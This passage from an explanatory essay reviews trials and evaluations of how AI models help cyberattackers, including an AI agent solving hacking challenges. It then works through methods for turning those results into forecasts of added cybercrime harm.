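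AI may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. If 40 novices had AI, 40 didn't, and 30% of those without it finished the easiest chain, an 18-point gain would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the trial could easily miss an effect large enough to matter. The speed figures also compare only people who finished. If AI helped some slower participants to finish at all, their times would make the speed-up look smaller.

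Converting an 18-point gain in the completion rate into a harm multiplier requires a baseline rate. If completion rose from 10% to 28%, attackers would succeed 2.8 times as often, but if it rose from 50% to 68%, they would succeed only 1.36 times as often.

The most useful finding may be that AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. They also found that the models' safeguards hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Criminals using a model without safeguards would not lose that time.

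*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment by Che, Poveda and colleagues, points in the same direction for novices. Some novices received code written by AI models from mid-2025, while others could use only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker performers gained most.

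Results from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. Hack The Box, which ran it, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not assigned agents at random, so those that used them may have differed in other ways. But supervising an agent takes different skills from asking a chatbot for help, so the two patterns could both be real. Who benefits matters for harm because skilled attackers are fewer than novices but can each do more damage.

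RAND's results were soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two models that were publicly available that April. Human participants had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

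Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such tasks. This is probably right for passive, unpatched systems like those in the challenges, although their retest included no novices. But no defender was trying to detect and remove the agent. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that testing only attacks leaves out whatever AI does for defenders.

### From a faster task to more harm

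Even a perfect measurement of task performance isn't a measurement of harm. Murray and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do, which leaves out attackers' behaviour, the choice of target and the path from one to the other. The following invented example starts from RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices and follows it through those later steps:

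| Step | Assumption | Rise in harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task | AI makes one task 2.2 times as fast | 120% if the task were the whole attack |
| Other bottlenecks | The task takes 30% of the attack's time | 20% |
| Adoption | 40% of attackers use AI | 7.8% |
| Targets | The extra attacks do half as much damage each | 3.9% |
| Defenders' response | Better defences cut all losses by 2% | 1.8% |

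The largest reduction comes from the other bottlenecks. If a task takes a share f of an attack's time and AI makes it s times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole attack = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If a task takes up 30% of an attack's time (f = 30%), even an AI model that did it instantly would speed up the whole attack by only 43%. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

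Criminals' adoption of AI is easier to observe than harm. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals write about AI tools on their forums and whether scam operations change how many workers they use. Changes in worker numbers are hard to interpret, though, because operations may need fewer trafficked workers if AI replaces scammers but may want more if it makes each worker much more productive.

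Extra attacks add less harm than earlier ones if attackers already choose the most profitable victims. A gang with time for 50% more attempts has to move on to firms with less money or better security. But AI could also raise the harm per attack by helping gangs find richer targets or pick out a victim's most valuable files.

How much defenders can offset AI's help to attackers depends on the time horizon. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help both sides find flaws, and to help attackers exploit them faster and defenders write patches faster. It does less to speed up patch installation. In data from 2008 to 2014, a patch took about 100 days to reach half of users, and attackers can exploit the flaw until the patch is installed. After six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit as software that AI has checked before release replaces older versions. A rise in harm measured over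 the first three months could therefore be much higher than the average over several years.

AI won't benefit all defenders equally. Large companies and rich countries do most of the security spending, so hospitals, small firms and poorer countries could suffer more attacks even while average defences improve. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the net effect could then be harmful.

The table makes AI look nearly harmless because it holds the number of attackers fixed. Suppose novices cause 5% of all harm, and AI triples the number of people who can carry out a novice's attack. If the newcomers behave like the existing novices, total harm rises by 10%, more than five times the 1.8% in the table. RAND's "onboarding" finding is some evidence that AI could bring in new attackers this way, though a trial can't measure how many people would turn to crime.

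### Weighting each estimate by its precision

A forecaster may end up with two estimates of the rise, a base rate from earlier jumps in attackers' abilities and an estimate based on the AI model itself. A standard way to combine them is to give each a weight equal to its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance:

combined estimate = (estimate A × precision A + estimate B × precision B) ÷ (precision A + precision B)

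The estimates in this formula should be logarithms when the quantity could be wrong by a large factor. As an invented example, suppose the estimate from earlier cases is a 10% rise, with a 90% interval of 2% to 50%, and an expert who has studied the new model expects a 100% rise, with an interval of 10% to 1,000%.

| | Rise | Log standard deviation | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.98 | 1.04 | 67% |
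| Expert's estimate | 100% | 1.40 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Combined | 21% | 0.80 | 1.55 | |

The combined estimate is 21%, with a 90% interval of about 6% to 80%. A simple average gives 55%. On a baseline of $500 billion, the added harm is about $106 billion using the combined estimate and $275 billion using the simple average.

The weights are reliable only if the intervals reflect how uncertain the estimates really are, and people often make their intervals too narrow. If the same expert had claimed to be 90% sure of a rise between 50% and 200%, the expert's weight would increase to 84% and the combined estimate to 70%. The base rate and the expert's figure would then be more than two standard deviations apart, which suggests that at least one of the intervals is wrong.

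The formula also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. In GovAI's worm survey, respondents read a summary of past attacks before answering, so their estimates already reflected part of that history. A forecaster who combined those answers with a base rate from the same attacks would count the history twice and get an interval that is too narrow. It would be better to ask experts about the AI model before showing them the history, or to use their informed answers as the final forecast.

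### Does anchoring hold forecasts too low?

The best argument for anchoring a forecast to past costs is that it shows how much harm an alarming forecast implies. Someone who reads that an AI agent completed hard hacking challenges for $20 may easily imagine that cybercrime will become ten times as damaging. With a baseline of $500 billion, that means $5 trillion a year, or roughly 4% of world output. A forecaster who predicts that much harm has to explain where so many extra attackers would come from, whom they would rob and why the victims would not defend themselves.

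Low forecasts have sometimes held up. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether observers would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster of more than $1 billion in a G20 country by the end of 2024. The 84 forecasters who answered gave it about a 1% chance, and no such disaster happened. This is only slight evidence that such a low forecast was right, since someone who had said 20% would also have expected no disaster.

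The argument against anchoring on past data is that AI may already have changed the conditions they describe. AISI estimates the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and models released later beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the November estimate implies a 2.8-fold increase and the February one a 5.9-fold increase. Forecasts based on the earlier trend were too low within months, and respondents in GovAI's survey now also appear to have put elite exploits too far in the future.

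These failures concern how fast AI improves, not how much harm attackers cause. The harm forecast could be wrong if the forecaster also assumes that harm will rise only a little because past rises were small. If a shortage of skilled attackers kept those rises small and AI ends the shortage, the past rises are a poor guide.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers a rough comparison between forecasters who lean on base rates and specialists who know the technology. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, to forecast long-term risks and nearer events. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, so this gives little reason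 to discard either approach. But people in both groups could use both kinds of evidence, so the result doesn't directly compare the two methods.

When conditions may have changed, a forecaster should keep the possibilities separate instead of averaging them into one estimate. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the old limits on attackers still hold, so harm rises by 10%, and a 30% chance that AI has removed them, so harm doubles. The expected rise is 37%, or $185 billion on a baseline of $500 billion. Precision weighting gave 21%, which puts the added harm almost exactly at a threshold of $100 billion. Neither possible outcome is close to that threshold, since harm would rise by $50 billion if the limits held and by $500 billion if they didn't.
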